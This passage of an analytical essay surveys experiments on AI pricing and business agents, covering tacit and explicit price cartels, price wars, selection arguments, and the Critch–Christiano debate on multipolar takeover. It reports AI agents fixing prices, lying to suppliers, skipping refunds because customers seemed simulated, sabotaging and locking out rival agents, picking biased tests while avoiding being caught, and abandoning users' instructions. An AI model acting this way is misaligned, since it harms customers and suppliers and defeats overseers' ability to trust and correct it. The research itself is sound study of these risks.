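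Bichler and colleagues found that other details of a pricing system could matter as much as the model it uses. They compared two ways of using language models to sell identical goods. In one, the agent chose a price every round after seeing both sellers' full price history. In the other, it saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 rounds, chose how often to charge each price on a list. Customers kept 15% of the surplus when both sellers used the first design and 95% when both used the second.

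The information available to the AI sellers caused most of the difference. In a market with slightly different products, switching from a single price to a list of probabilities left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the record with a summary, roughly halved the index. Combining all the changes lowered it to 0.13.

But hiding prices doesn't always help customers. In one run that mixed the two styles, the better-informed agent kept returning to a high price. The other agent couldn't see this, but it noticed that its sales held up when it charged more, so it kept raising its price, staying just below its rival's, and earned 71% of the profit. This was a single run, so the split might not recur.

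### Why copies might match each other's prices

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, much as agents running rival vending machines have done by email. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny.

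Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The evidence is strong for the first, in which the agents made an explicit agreement. The second is harder to judge, because identical sellers in ordinary competition also end up at the same price, just above cost. To tell the difference, we would need to know how far the matched prices stood above the wholesale price, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Sellers who want to keep prices high without talking have to settle on the same price, and copies of one model have an advantage because they tend to find the same choice obvious. In Lee's experiment, Claude sellers opened at $2.50 and Gemini sellers at $3.00 in all 220 cases for each model. Anthropic saw agents make matching choices outside markets too. The 18 agents mentioned earlier chose one name for their copies of a software project, and several agents in a writing workshop, with no guidance on subject,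 titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

Agents that make the same choice can all be worse off for it. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. Copies of a model that favours undercutting would likewise all undercut. Lee's results also show that sellers don't need to be copies of one model to keep prices high, since Gemini and Claude did so together at least as well as either did alone.

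### Sellers that cut prices below cost

*Agent Bazaar* produced the opposite result. Its five sellers each started with $500 and paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrived each day, and in the main version each compared three sellers and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran all the sellers, 87% went bankrupt within a year, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini and GPT sellers repeatedly undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. Prices then rose to about 3.5 times the cost of stock because few sellers were left.

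Bertrand's theory does not predict sales below cost, since no seller gains from them immediately. A seller might accept losses to drive out its rivals and charge more later. The surviving sellers did later charge more, but the study doesn't show that they planned to.

Some of the bankruptcies would be likely even with sensible pricing. If five sellers share 30 customers a day equally and each customer buys one unit, each seller needs to charge at least $1.33 to cover its stock and overheads. Competition that pushes the price towards $1 will therefore bankrupt some of them, even if nobody sells stock for less than it cost. The simulation also taxes 5% of each seller's cash. If it does so daily, as the paper's formula implies, a seller that lost all its customers and bought no more stock would be bankrupt in about 51 days.

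The researchers told some sellers never to price below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. When each customer looked at only one seller, giving these instructions to three of the five sellers kept bankruptcies at 20% or less for every model. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of sellers went bankrupt even if every seller had the instructions. A seller that holds its price while every customer can find a cheaper rival sells very little and still has to pay its overheads.

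Training worked better. The researchers used reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, in simulated 32-day markets, starting with markets in which all five sellers had the stabilising instructions. During training, the share of sellers that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Among sellers without those instructions, it rose from zero to 68%. But the trained model faced only a fixed copy of the original model, so a rival that adapted to it might still undercut it.

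Prices in the trained markets settled near $2.00, twice the cost of stock and about 67 cents more than five sellers would need to break even. The researchers count this as success because their score for this market rewards survival, stability and profit, but not low prices. Researchers studying collusion might count the same prices as a failure. Claude Sonnet's sellers, which all survived, charged $1.94 on average. Avoiding a destructive price war and tacitly colluding can be the same behavior, distinguished only by how far prices are above costs.

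### How people price in the laboratory

In 2000 the economists Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published an experiment that resembles Bertrand's model. Each player named a whole number from 2 to 100, and whoever named the lowest won that amount. In theory, everyone should name 2. Pairs named much higher numbers, even though players changed opponents every round and so could not build up trust. With three or four players, the winning numbers fell towards 2 as the rounds went on. In 2004 Huck, Normann and Oechssler found a similar pattern in markets where people chose quantities, with pairs sometimes colluding but groups of four or five not doing so.

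Some language models have colluded in groups of four, which people rarely do. Lee's four Claude sellers earned most of a monopolist's extra profit, and in one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents held the highest price allowed from round 74 onwards. The comparison is loose, because the people played at most a few dozen rounds and the agents played hundreds. A fairer test puts people and programs in the same market. Tobias Werner did this in 2021 with Q-learning programs and found that markets could become more collusive when programs set the prices.

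Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu on managers who set prices. Managers with weaker reasoning skills overestimated how much they would earn by undercutting, fought more price wars and made less profit, while more skilled managers preferred to keep prices high. If AI models follow the same pattern, more capable ones might collude more, but the evidence is mixed. *Agent Bazaar* found no link between a model's size and its score. In Keppo and colleagues' study, a large model paired with a smaller one reached almost the same price as two large models, with the large model leading and the smaller one following.

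### Cartel, competition or price war

High prices are most likely when a few sellers meet repeatedly, can see one another's prices and are told to value long-run profit. They are also likely when the sellers run models that set high opening prices and soon stop adjusting them. Ordinary competition is more likely when agents see only their own results, aim only for the next sale, or face a rival that keeps undercutting. A collapse requires further conditions. In *Agent Bazaar*, the sellers had overheads to cover, customers could easily find the cheapest seller, and enough sellers kept cutting prices that it was costly for the others not to follow.

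All three outcomes also happen among human firms, so any of them would fit the claim that AI agents behave like a market. The same model can produce different outcomes. Gemini 3 Flash ran the sellers that undercut one another into bankruptcy in *Agent Bazaar*, and it ran the four agents that held their prices at the maximum allowed in Bichler and colleagues' market. The two markets differed in their costs, their customers and what the agents could see.

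A remedy for one outcome can make another worse. Letting customers compare more sellers is a standard way to weaken a cartel, but in *Agent Bazaar* it led to more bankruptcies and then higher prices. Telling sellers not to match rivals' price cuts protects them from a price war, but it would also help keep a cartel together if the sellers were already making a good profit. Choosing between these measures requires knowing how far prices are above or below the sellers' full costs, including overheads.

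## Is the behaviour due to the competition or to the agent?

Sellers run by Gemini 3 Flash kept prices high in one simulated market, but most of them went bankrupt in another. Sellers run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived in that second market, so both the market and the model seem to matter. Economists have long argued that individual traders' character makes little difference, and some people who worry about AI make a similar claim about AI agents.

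### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

Armen Alchian set out the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Managers can't know in advance which decision will bring the most profit, so the aim of maximising profit gives them little guidance. But firms that make a profit, whether through skill or luck, stay open, and firms that keep making losses close. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might praise their foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the drivers stranded there can set off again, so the traffic shifts to that road without any driver changing route.

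Milton Friedman used the same idea in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He pointed out that we can predict where a tree's leaves will grow by assuming that each tries to catch as much sunlight as possible, although leaves don't try to do anything. Managers may likewise go by habit or hunches, without trying to maximise profit. Friedman argued that a firm prospers if its choices happen to be close to the most profitable ones, and otherwise loses money until it closes or someone adds funds. The firms that economists observe will therefore mostly look like profit-maximisers.

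Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) showed that some orderly results don't need selection. Suppose shoppers each have £12 to spend on drinks and snacks, which cost £1 each, and they divide the money at random. On average they spend £6 on drinks and buy six. If the price of a drink rises to £2, they still spend £6 on drinks on average but buy only three. Demand falls, as textbooks predict, though no shopper has paid attention to the price. Even if each shopper receives another £6, enough to afford the old average basket, they buy 4.5 drinks on average instead of six. Gode and Sunder's random traders were a later version of this idea.

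These arguments don't show whether competition makes conduct better or worse. In Alchian's story, who survives depends on where the petrol is. Selection removes liars if customers catch them and leave. If customers can't detect the lies, as with the tainted coffee, it removes honest sellers instead. Training agents to be honest would then achieve little, because owners would lose money on them and replace them. Becker's argument is narrower. A budget limits how much stock an agent can buy, but it doesn't limit lying, because a false claim in an email costs nothing.

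### What selection needs

Selection changes a population only under four conditions. The members must differ, or removing some of them changes nothing. Survival must depend on results. The traits that led to success must persist. The economist Sidney Winter stressed this condition in a 1964 critique of the selection argument, since a firm that got rich by a fluke won't keep behaving profitably. Finally, there must be enough time. Suppose one seller in 100 cheats, and cheats' sales grow 10% a month faster than honest sellers' sales. The cheats will have half the market after about four years. If their advantage is only 1% a month, they will need more than 38 years.

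The kinds of reward pressure that AI agents face meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Pressure | Variation | Survival depends on results | Traits persist | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Many different outputs | High-scoring outputs become more likely | In the model's weights | Many rounds of training |
| A goal in the instructions | Not needed | No | Only while the instructions are in context | None |
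| A threat of removal | None if the agents are copies | Only if someone carries it out | Only if replacements copy the survivors | Usually one short simulation |
| Owners switching models | Several models on sale | Yes, if owners drop models that earn less | As long as owners keep the model | Months or years |

Reinforcement learning comes closest to market competition, but the competitors are one model's possible outputs, and the developer's score takes the place of profit. El and Zou similarly trained models on the sales pitches that won the most votes. An agent's character may therefore come from competition during training. If a model lies as soon as it enters a market, the cause may be a score its developer used months earlier rather than the rivals it meets there.

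An agent told to maximise profit may behave differently, as several of So's models did, but this isn't selection, because nobody removes the versions that earn less and the successful ones don't spread.

A threat of removal leads to selection only if someone carries it out and replaces the removed agents with copies of the survivors. Experiments rarely do this. In Sakib and colleagues' meme network, the agents reacted to the removal rule, but the successful agents' habits did not pass to others. In *Agent Bazaar*, the Gemini sellers that survived ran on the same model as those that went bankrupt, so the bankruptcies could not leave a better kind of seller behind.

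Owners who switch models come closest to what Alchian described. A shopkeeper selects between models by dropping a pricing agent that loses money and buying the one a successful neighbour uses, even if neither shopkeeper knows why one model earns more.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, imagines where choices like the shopkeeper's could lead. In its main story, software companies sell managers an AI assistant that recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

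Each company in the web aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. For a time goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

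Two other versions change who does what but end the same way as the first. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the other, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

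Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone.

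Critch describes competitive pressure in the production web as a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. If one company slows down to be careful, faster rivals take its business, and production speeds up anyway. Aligning or shutting down one AI system would therefore not be enough. Critch wants AI agents to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, but also wants to reduce competitive pressure and replace some competition with more cooperative arrangements.

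The story meets all four conditions for selection because Critch wrote them in. Companies differ in how far they automate, the slow ones fall behind, the software stays in use, and the process runs for years. The story shows how these conditions could occur together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

### Firms whose AI systems serve their owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that we can predict from competition how much these companies will produce, but not who gets the proceeds. A company whose AI faithfully served the shareholders would also automate everything, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could, then use the resources as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran desperately short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as the AI in Critch's story works to build factories.

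On this view, competition gives a company a reason to produce, but not to value production for its own sake. Christiano suspected that the AI systems in the story were misaligned with their owners. If so, the disaster would come from the familiar problem of getting a single AI to do what its owner wants, and solving that problem would prevent it.

One answer to Christiano is that a company that spends money on people will grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything. Christiano anticipated this and thought the loss would be very small. If two companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on what they own, and one reinvests all of it while the other gives 1% of its earnings to people, the generous company will still be 91% as large as its rival after a century. If it gave away half its earnings, it would be less than 1% as large, so Christiano's argument works only if serving people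 costs little.

Critch agreed that keeping an AI aligned with its owners' wishes would put companies at little disadvantage in the long run, but expected a large disadvantage early on, when companies have to choose between speed and supervision. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that its decisions are the ones the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI obeys its owners throughout, though it may warn the board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. The board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none wants to be the only slow one.

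If the unsupervised company grows 20% a year and the careful one 10%, the careful one will be less than a fifth of its rival's size after 20 years.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. If a system preserves 99.99% of what people want at each step, almost nothing is left after a million steps. This calculation assumes that errors build up uncorrected. Owners could prevent that by checking regularly, but the boards in Critch's example gave up checking.

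Christiano and Critch both described the outcome as a bargaining failure, because everyone ends up in a system that nobody wants, but they disagreed about how likely it is. Christiano asked why a company's AI would not warn the board and seek cooperation, since the outcome would also be disastrous for the AI's own goals. Another commenter added that owners could ask well-aligned AI systems to design more cooperative ones. Critch expected bargaining to fail unless researchers made significant progress on how AI systems negotiate and how transparent they are to one another. Critch also noted that agreements between competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law.

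Part of this dispute depends on how much profit a company loses by supervising its AI, which researchers could measure. They could run the same simulated business with an agent that needs its owner's approval for large decisions and with one that doesn't, and compare the profits. If the gap were small and stayed small as models improved, companies could afford to supervise, which would support Christiano. If the gap were large, and owners who had fallen behind gave up their right of approval, Critch's story would look more plausible.

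In another experiment, researchers could give every competing company an agent that reliably follows its owner's wishes, then ask the owners whether they like the result. Simulations can't show whether real companies and governments would manage to agree on limits.

### Machines that build machines

Critch's story leaves open how a small flaw in an AI system could grow under competition. Ely and Szentes (2024) model this mathematically in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Each firm runs one machine, which uses electricity to produce output. The machine's software turns the first h units of output into new machines and the rest into goods for people. The new machines run the same software, apart from occasional small copying errors.

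Each machine lasts for one round, so the efficient value of h is 1, which is just enough for a machine to replace itself. If a machine produces 3 units, efficient software makes one new machine and 2 units of goods, while software with h at 1.1 makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods. If nothing limited their growth, machines with h at 1.1 would be about 117 times as numerous after 50 rounds, while the number of efficient machines would stay the same. This happens because the software makes more copies, even though nobody in the model wants that outcome and the software has no goals.

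A market can stop machines that make too many machines from spreading if buyers can read the software exactly. These machines then sell for less, profit-seeking firms use them less, and they die out. Ely and Szentes proved that the efficient outcome is stable under perfect transparency.

Competition no longer eliminates flawed machines if buyers can judge a machine only by a noisy signal of its output, however accurate that signal is. A machine with h slightly above 1 looks almost the same as an efficient one, so prices hardly penalise it, but it still makes slightly more copies. Ely and Szentes proved that as the flaw gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage.

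Let ε be the amount by which h exceeds 1, and suppose, using invented numbers, that the advantage is ε and the penalty is 10ε². A machine with an ε of 0.2 has an advantage of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.4, so it dies out. A machine with an ε of 0.05 has an advantage of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.025, so it spreads. Better monitoring might raise the penalty to 100ε², but any machine with an ε below 0.01 would still spread. In the model, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

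In the argument between Christiano and Critch, the result supports Critch's point that an almost perfectly aligned system can still lead to disaster, because selection can magnify a small flaw. It also supports Christiano's point that competition does no harm if the AI systems serve their purpose exactly, provided buyers can verify this.

The model's pessimistic result depends on machines passing their software to the machines they build, as organisms pass on genes. A manufacturer who installed the same tested software in every new machine would prevent this inheritance. Ely and Szentes mention AI systems that help to train other AI systems as a present-day example of inheritance, but people still choose which of those systems to release. The result also describes the economy's eventual state, which could take a long time to reach. A machine type that makes 1% more copies than the others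 needs about 70 rounds to double in number relative to them, even with no penalty.

### Swapping the model

If competitive pressure determines behaviour regardless of the agent, replacing one AI model with another in the same setting should make little difference. The pricing games with mixed models cast doubt on this, since four Claude sellers kept prices much higher than four DeepSeek sellers did. Vending-Bench Arena, the year-long vending simulation described earlier, is a richer setting for the same test.

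Andon Labs, which built the competition, also runs a single-player version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. The simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels (agreements between rivals to keep prices up) less often than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs also found none of the lying and manipulation it had seen in some of those models. Opus 4.8 still threatened rivals with price wars if they left a cartel, and after one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

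Two weeks later, Andon Labs put Opus 4.8 in the same Arena as Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three had the same customers, market and goal. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 started every cartel in the five runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations but never sent any, and GPT-5.5 never accepted one.

Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more chances to propose a cartel. This explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high. Together, these figures imply that it sent at least about twelve times as many such emails. Fable 5 also recognized that price-fixing was wrong. In one run it described the practice as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement that could pass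 as "market stabilization".

In separate business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The gap is suggestive, but two models with the same underlying tendency would show a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

The next round of results, from July, involved newer models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals across all the runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The article does not give the number of truces each model made, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 broke a larger share of its truces or just made more of them. Breaking a truce gives the rival a reason to complain, but it benefits customers if the truce was an agreement to keep prices high.

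Refunds are a clearer sign of how an agent treats customers. Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. So the competition in the Arena did not force agents to ignore refund requests.

TechRepublic also presented Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as a result of competition, but the Andon Labs leaderboard lists it as the model's average when running a vending business alone. GPT-6 Astra has since beaten that record with $15,515.

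In the September results, two versions from one company behaved very differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it every time and never took part.

| Reported | Model | Price cartels in the Arena |
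|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined some, fewer than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five runs |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted invitations only |
| June | GPT-5.5 | Never accepted |
| September | Claude Opus 5 (earlier games) | Proposed or joined in all six games |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Never took part |
| September | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

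Competition can't be the whole explanation for differences this large. But in most of these comparisons, the rivals changed along with the model. Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, so it may have faced less temptation to collude than Opus 5 did. Rivals can matter, since GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels in an earlier test alongside Claude Opus 4.7 but later turned down Fable 5's cartel. A clean test would replace one agent, keep all the others and repeat the game many times.

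### Lying without a rival

Some of the misconduct occurred without a competitor. In September, all three new models lied to suppliers, and several of the examples Andon Labs quotes come from solo runs. In one, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

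A solo agent still operates in a market of a kind, because it bargains with suppliers, and its lie about sodas saved it 35 cents a can. But no rival was undercutting the agent or would have replaced it if it had paid the full price. A profit goal and a supplier who could not check the claim were enough for the agent to lie.

Rivals did affect profits, for all three models.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
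|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model earned 12% to 27% less when it shared the location. Becker's argument leads us to expect this sort of result, because agents that share a limited number of customers will earn less on average, whatever their motives. The setting predicts the drop in earnings well, but it is much worse at predicting which agent will propose a cartel or pay a refund.

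### Simulated customers and absent managers

The models often knew that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to say what they would do in a real shop. Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes thought about what punishment the designers might have programmed. Andon Labs found that when it turned down a cartel, it seemed to be acting from fear of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had instead written that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

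Two agents can behave equally well in one setting and differ in another. An agent that declines to collude because it might get caught will probably collude when nobody is looking, while one that declines on principle may not. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, but it lied to suppliers and fixed prices. Andon Labs tentatively suggested that the model avoided acts that would be easy to detect rather than those that would do the most harm. Varying the chance of detection while keeping the harm the same would test this.

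In the July games, agents could report problems to their management, but TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch, reported that every message got the same automated reply and led to no action. These conditions resemble those in a company that ignores complaints. The games do not show what the same models would do if a manager answered, or if a regulator could fine their owner.

The Arena also lacks most of the conditions for selection. The agents' weights do not change during a game, and an agent that does badly usually keeps its place until the year ends, when nobody replaces it with a copy of the winner. The swaps show that a year of rivalry does not make different models behave the same way, but Alchian's claim was about which competitors would survive many such years.

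Researchers could test that claim by running the Arena repeatedly and replacing the last-placed agent with a copy of the winner after each run. Applying this rule once would have had opposite effects on conduct in June and September. In June, Fable 5 finished last, so the rule would have removed the model that started every cartel. In September, it would have removed Grok 4.7, which finished $164 behind Opus 5.5, and added a second copy of GPT-6 Sol, which had lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for.

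## Property, contracts, reputation and penalties for AI agents

A shopkeeper who loses customers to a neighbour's vending machine does better to sell cheaper drinks than to smash the machine, because anyone who breaks it has to pay for it. Hadfield and Koh point out that voluntary trade depends on property law, contract law and agency law (the rules on when one person's actions bind another). People built these institutions for themselves and their firms, and both usually keep one name for years and have something to lose. But an AI agent owns nothing, and its owner can copy, reset or rename it in seconds.

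### Ownership, promises and a good name

Property gives someone the right to decide what happens to a thing, so anyone else who wants it has to ask or pay. An AI agent instead has permissions, such as a password or an administrator's account. These determine what the software lets the agent do, not what it has a right to do. An agent with an administrator's account can delete another agent's work even if nobody wanted it to.

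Courts enforce contracts between people. Software can enforce simple ones, for instance by releasing a payment only when the goods arrive, but it can't easily judge whether a car repair was any good. An agent's promise may also bind nobody. Hadfield and Koh write that, under the usual rules, an agent's actions bind the person it works for only within the authority that person gave it, or appeared to give it. An instruction to go and make $1 million leaves those limits almost entirely undefined.

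Reputation keeps sellers honest only if a good name is expensive to replace. Suppose a trusted seller earns £5 a day more than an unknown one, and it takes 30 days of honest trading to become trusted. A cheat who has to start again loses roughly £150, so a £100 fraud is unprofitable. The same fraud becomes profitable if the cheat can buy another seller's clean record for £20. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents should be able to trade such records, and note that agents might erase or falsify their records if record-keeping is poor.

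Lasting identity is a legal invention, and AI agents do not yet have a registry that establishes it. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract.

Reputation also depends on customers acting on what they learn. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose between options, such as routes, using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out which source was unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of two Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A record of past cheating would do little to protect buyers that ignore it, like most of the GPT-5.1 buyers described earlier.

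### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's August 2026 report also describes agents competing over something none of them owned. Three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same Python server program. Each had instructions to use a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and none knew at first that the others existed.

Every model tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the system and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. In some episodes, the agents never resolved the conflict.

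With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace, so the high truce rate doesn't mean that the model behaved well throughout.

The agents were rivals but not in a market, because they had nothing to sell one another and none could refuse to deal with the others and carry on with its own work. In Coase's example, the farmer and the cattle-raiser can bargain because the law has settled who pays for the trampled crops. Nobody had settled which agent could choose the codebase's language. If the codebase had an owner whose decision all three agents accepted, they would have had no reason to fight. Calling the sabotage "cut-throat competition" misses this cause, and firms don't usually compete by sabotaging each other.

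The truces show that some models can restore order without a court. In many of them, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. Every model had the same set-up, so the lack of property did not make lasting conflict inevitable. But the agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may make agreement easier than it would be between different models.

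A truce can also disregard the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents gave up the codebase, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. Agents that can make agreements without a court can also make harmful ones, like the minimum prices that Anthropic's sellers agreed on in the pricing game.

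### Published rules and escalating fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether penalties would stop firms run by AI agents from dividing a market between them. Two agents each ran a firm and chose how much of the same two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but they could limit competition by specialising in different products.

The study compared agents under no rules against collusion, under a written ban in their instructions, and under a "governance graph", a public list of the statuses a firm can have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that move it from one to another. In the last condition, a simple program with no language model checked the firms' output for signs of market division. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could not produce at all.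 Firms could earn back good standing, and every round the agents saw their status, the penalties and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more divided the market was than at the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
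|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the collusion score in all six pairings, while the written ban made little difference overall. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the score was higher with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9).

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the program that issued fines looked for the same things the score measures, specialisation and concentration. Agents could have learned to look less specialised while still producing too little. The 16% fall in profit suggests that competition did increase, but the fines may account for some of it. The notices also included advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The fines did not stop all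 collusion. The program issued 427 of them, nearly five per run, along with 303 warnings and 12 suspensions.

The reasoning behind the fines is the same as for firms. If collusion brings in an extra Δπ per round, the chance of a penalty is p and the penalty costs S, then collusion doesn't pay when

p × S ≥ Δπ

Each vending-machine owner earns £25 a day more when both charge £3 than when both charge £2.50. If an inspector catches them one day in ten, the fine has to be at least £250 each to cancel that gain on average.

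### A penalty that the agents didn't know about

Agents can respond to a penalty without being told it exists. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, then tested three ways of lowering prices. The first warned the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second secretly reduced the profits the agents saw by a penalty that grew with how much and how long they had overcharged. The third added another seller that set random prices around $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

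These results are for the instructions that stressed profit, with seven runs of each version. The collusion index here compares prices instead of profits.

| Measure | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

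Adding the third seller lowers the competitive price to about $1.38, which is the figure used in the last row. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more, average prices were already below the competitive level and stayed there under every measure.

Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that they had noticed the deductions. High prices looked less profitable to them. The third seller had the largest effect, even though it wasn't trying to undercut anyone. But adding a real competitor is much harder for a regulator than adding a penalty.

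The penalty grew with the overcharge because of a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a lasting cartel settles on. If the vending-machine owners face the same £250 fine whether they charge £2.60 or £3, and decide to risk it, they may as well charge £3. Damages that rise with the overcharge give them a reason to charge less.

Garra describes the results as exploratory, since they come from one model and few runs. The simulated regulator's formula also used the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. An agent might learn to keep its price just under that estimate.

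### Who learns from a fine?

In both experiments, the penalty appeared in the agents' records, which they used to decide what to do next. Real fines seldom reach an agent this way. A court fines the company, perhaps years later, and the company pays. Its managers will remember the fine, but its pricing agent has the same instructions and weights as before, so in the same market it will tend to set the same price. Even if the agent saw the penalty, it will have no trace of it once somebody clears its records.

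The owner therefore has to change the agent, but may not know which part of its behaviour caused the trouble. Adding a ban to the instructions barely worked in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment. *Agent Bazaar* used retraining to stop destructive price wars, but many owners rent their models and can't retrain them. Fining one owner also leaves every other copy of the model unchanged.

Putting the penalty in the agent's records may not be enough to deter it. In Sakib and colleagues' meme network, agents did not choose fewer harmful memes when the risk of removal rose. For a penalty to work, the agent has to connect it with what it did and care about what it loses.

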